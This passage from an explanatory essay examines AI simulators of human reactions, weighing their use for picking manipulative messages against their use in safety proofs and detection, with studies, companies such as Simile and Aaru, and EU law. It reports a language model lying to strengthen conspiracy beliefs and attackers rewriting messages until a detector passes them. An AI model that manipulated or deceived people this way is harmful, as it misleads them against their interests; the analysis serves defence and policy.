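A manipulator benefits from any average improvement, whereas a safety proof needs a small error for every message. Suppose the true effects of candidate messages have a standard deviation of σ, and the simulator's predictions have a correlation of r with them. If both are normally distributed, sending the message with the highest prediction has an expected advantage over a random one of

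r × σ × m

where m is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation r | Advantage with 20 candidates | Advantage with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.2 | 0.37σ | 0.65σ |
| 0.5 | 0.93σ | 1.62σ |

The advantage is positive for any correlation above zero. A developer could prove almost nothing with a simulator whose correlation is 0.2, but if σ is one percentage point, using it to choose among 20 candidates would persuade about 3,700 more people in an audience of a million.

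Manipulators can also discard failures. If a prediction error leads the simulator to rank a useless message highest, they can drop it after a small trial and try another. They can choose topics and audiences that the simulator predicts well, whereas a medical assistant has to answer whatever patients ask, and its developer learns of a failure only after a patient has stopped the medicine. Manipulators can act without justifying the assumptions behind a simulated experiment. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes experiments on simulated people as correct "only by assumption", and finds the assumptions hardest to justify where simulation would help most.

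A simulator may therefore become useful for manipulation long before it is accurate enough to support a proof. Selecting text by its predicted persuasiveness already gives measurable gains, but the smallest reported gaps between simulated and human survey answers are more than a thousand times too large for the medicine example.

Simulators' poor accuracy for individuals limits their use for tailoring manipulative messages to each person. The Columbia twins' average correlation with their human counterparts was only about 0.2. Tailoring is harder still, because a manipulator would have to predict which message works better on this person than on others, and knowing that someone is generally trusting isn't enough to predict that. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including a personalized reward model, and gained only 0.43 points on average.

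Choosing one message for a large audience doesn't require accurate predictions about each person, because errors about individuals can cancel out. The correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and real treatment effects is more relevant here. But those experiments compared quite different messages, and ranking small changes in wording is probably harder.

For now, simulators add only modestly to the danger of manipulation. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, far more than the reward model added to advanced models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had large cash incentives and time to prepare. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can get one without a simulator, and a large platform can test messages directly on its users. A simulator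 helps most when testing on real people would be slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

### The case for defensive simulators

People defending against manipulation may need simulators too. A filter that checks facts will miss an accurate message arranged to frighten a patient, but a good simulator might predict the fear. Defenders can also run a simulator on a message before anyone reads it.

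Small average advantages help a defender who only wants to reduce manipulation, just as they help a manipulator. A detector that catches 30% of manipulative messages is worth having if people review what it flags. Defenders therefore have the harder task only when they promise a guarantee rather than an average improvement. Dezfouli and colleagues also showed a benign use when their program made the two players' earnings more equal.

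Readable simulators could make detection more useful by showing which part of a message changes the reader's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) presents a simulator that splits a persuader's message into separate claims, updates a network of beliefs by the rules of probability, and then writes the simulated person's reply. In the paper's study of 171 people, conversations with AI persuaders changed opinions significantly more than control conversations did.

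But a detector also helps attackers who can query it, because they can keep rewriting a message until it passes. Some defenses avoid this problem by not using a reader model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the model was free to lie, it could substantially strengthen or weaken belief in the theory, though later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This protects users of a chatbot whose operator wants it to be honest, but not against someone who runs an openly available model without the instruction, or against a misleading arrangement of true statements.

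### Companies that sell simulated people

Businesses already pay for simulators that would be useless for a safety proof. Joon Sung Park, who led the work on interview-based agents, co-founded Simile with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. SiliconANGLE (2026) names the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health and the Australian telecom company Telstra among its first customers. They can use Simile's simulator to test, for example, how people would react to a change in an app. *The Human Layer of AI*, a statement by Bain Capital Ventures, one of Simile's investors, announces more than $200 million in funding at a valuation of $2 billion. It lists politics among the fields that simulation could transform.

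Its competitor Aaru builds simulated populations from data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, reports that its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the advertising company Interpublic. In one test, Aaru reran a survey by the accounting firm EY asking whether people would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. In the real survey, 82% said yes, but according to Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh, only 20% to 30% of heirs actually do. The simulation predicted about 40%. A marketer would prefer that figure to the survey's, although it is still at least 10 percentage points too high.

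Koh also said that Aaru could not predict the behavior of particular people such as Donald Trump, even with decades of their public statements. This fits the weak results for digital twins. Clients most often ask Aaru to simulate people who take GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. Koh says many of these people hide it even from their families. He did not disclose which clients asked or why. A company could use such a simulation to write clearer safety information or to find the messages that best exploit patients' worries.

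### Law, consent and access

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses but not simulators themselves. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

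Deceiving a patient into stopping a necessary medicine could meet all these conditions. A campaign that uses accurate claims to move average opinion by half a point probably would not, because no particular reader's judgment is clearly impaired. Regulators would also have to show what people would have decided without the message, as researchers must when they try to establish that a chatbot caused harm.

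Consent is most relevant to digital twins. Someone who gives a two-hour interview for research hasn't necessarily agreed to let an advertiser query their twin. Under the EU's data protection law, using personal data to predict someone's behavior counts as profiling, and people have the right to object to profiling for direct marketing. But consent protects only the people whose data go into the model. In the game with two squares, data from 484 people let a program influence 157 others, who could not have protected themselves by refusing to provide data.

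Restricting access could help more. Park and colleagues proposed letting researchers freely see their agents' combined answers to fixed questions, but requiring a review before anyone could ask individual agents new questions. This would make it hard to search for messages that work on a particular participant. A company could similarly limit how many messages each customer may test. However, the formula for the manipulator's advantage suggests that cutting the number of candidate messages from 1,000 to 20, a 98% reduction, would reduce the advantage by only 42%.

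Access rules also can't stop the spread of simulators that take little compute to build. Jung and An plan to release their trained click predictors, the smallest of which has fewer than a billion parameters. Behavioral data is scarcer than compute, and large platforms and retailers already hold it. These companies have millions of records of what makes people click or buy, but very few that show whether a message led a patient to stop taking a medicine.
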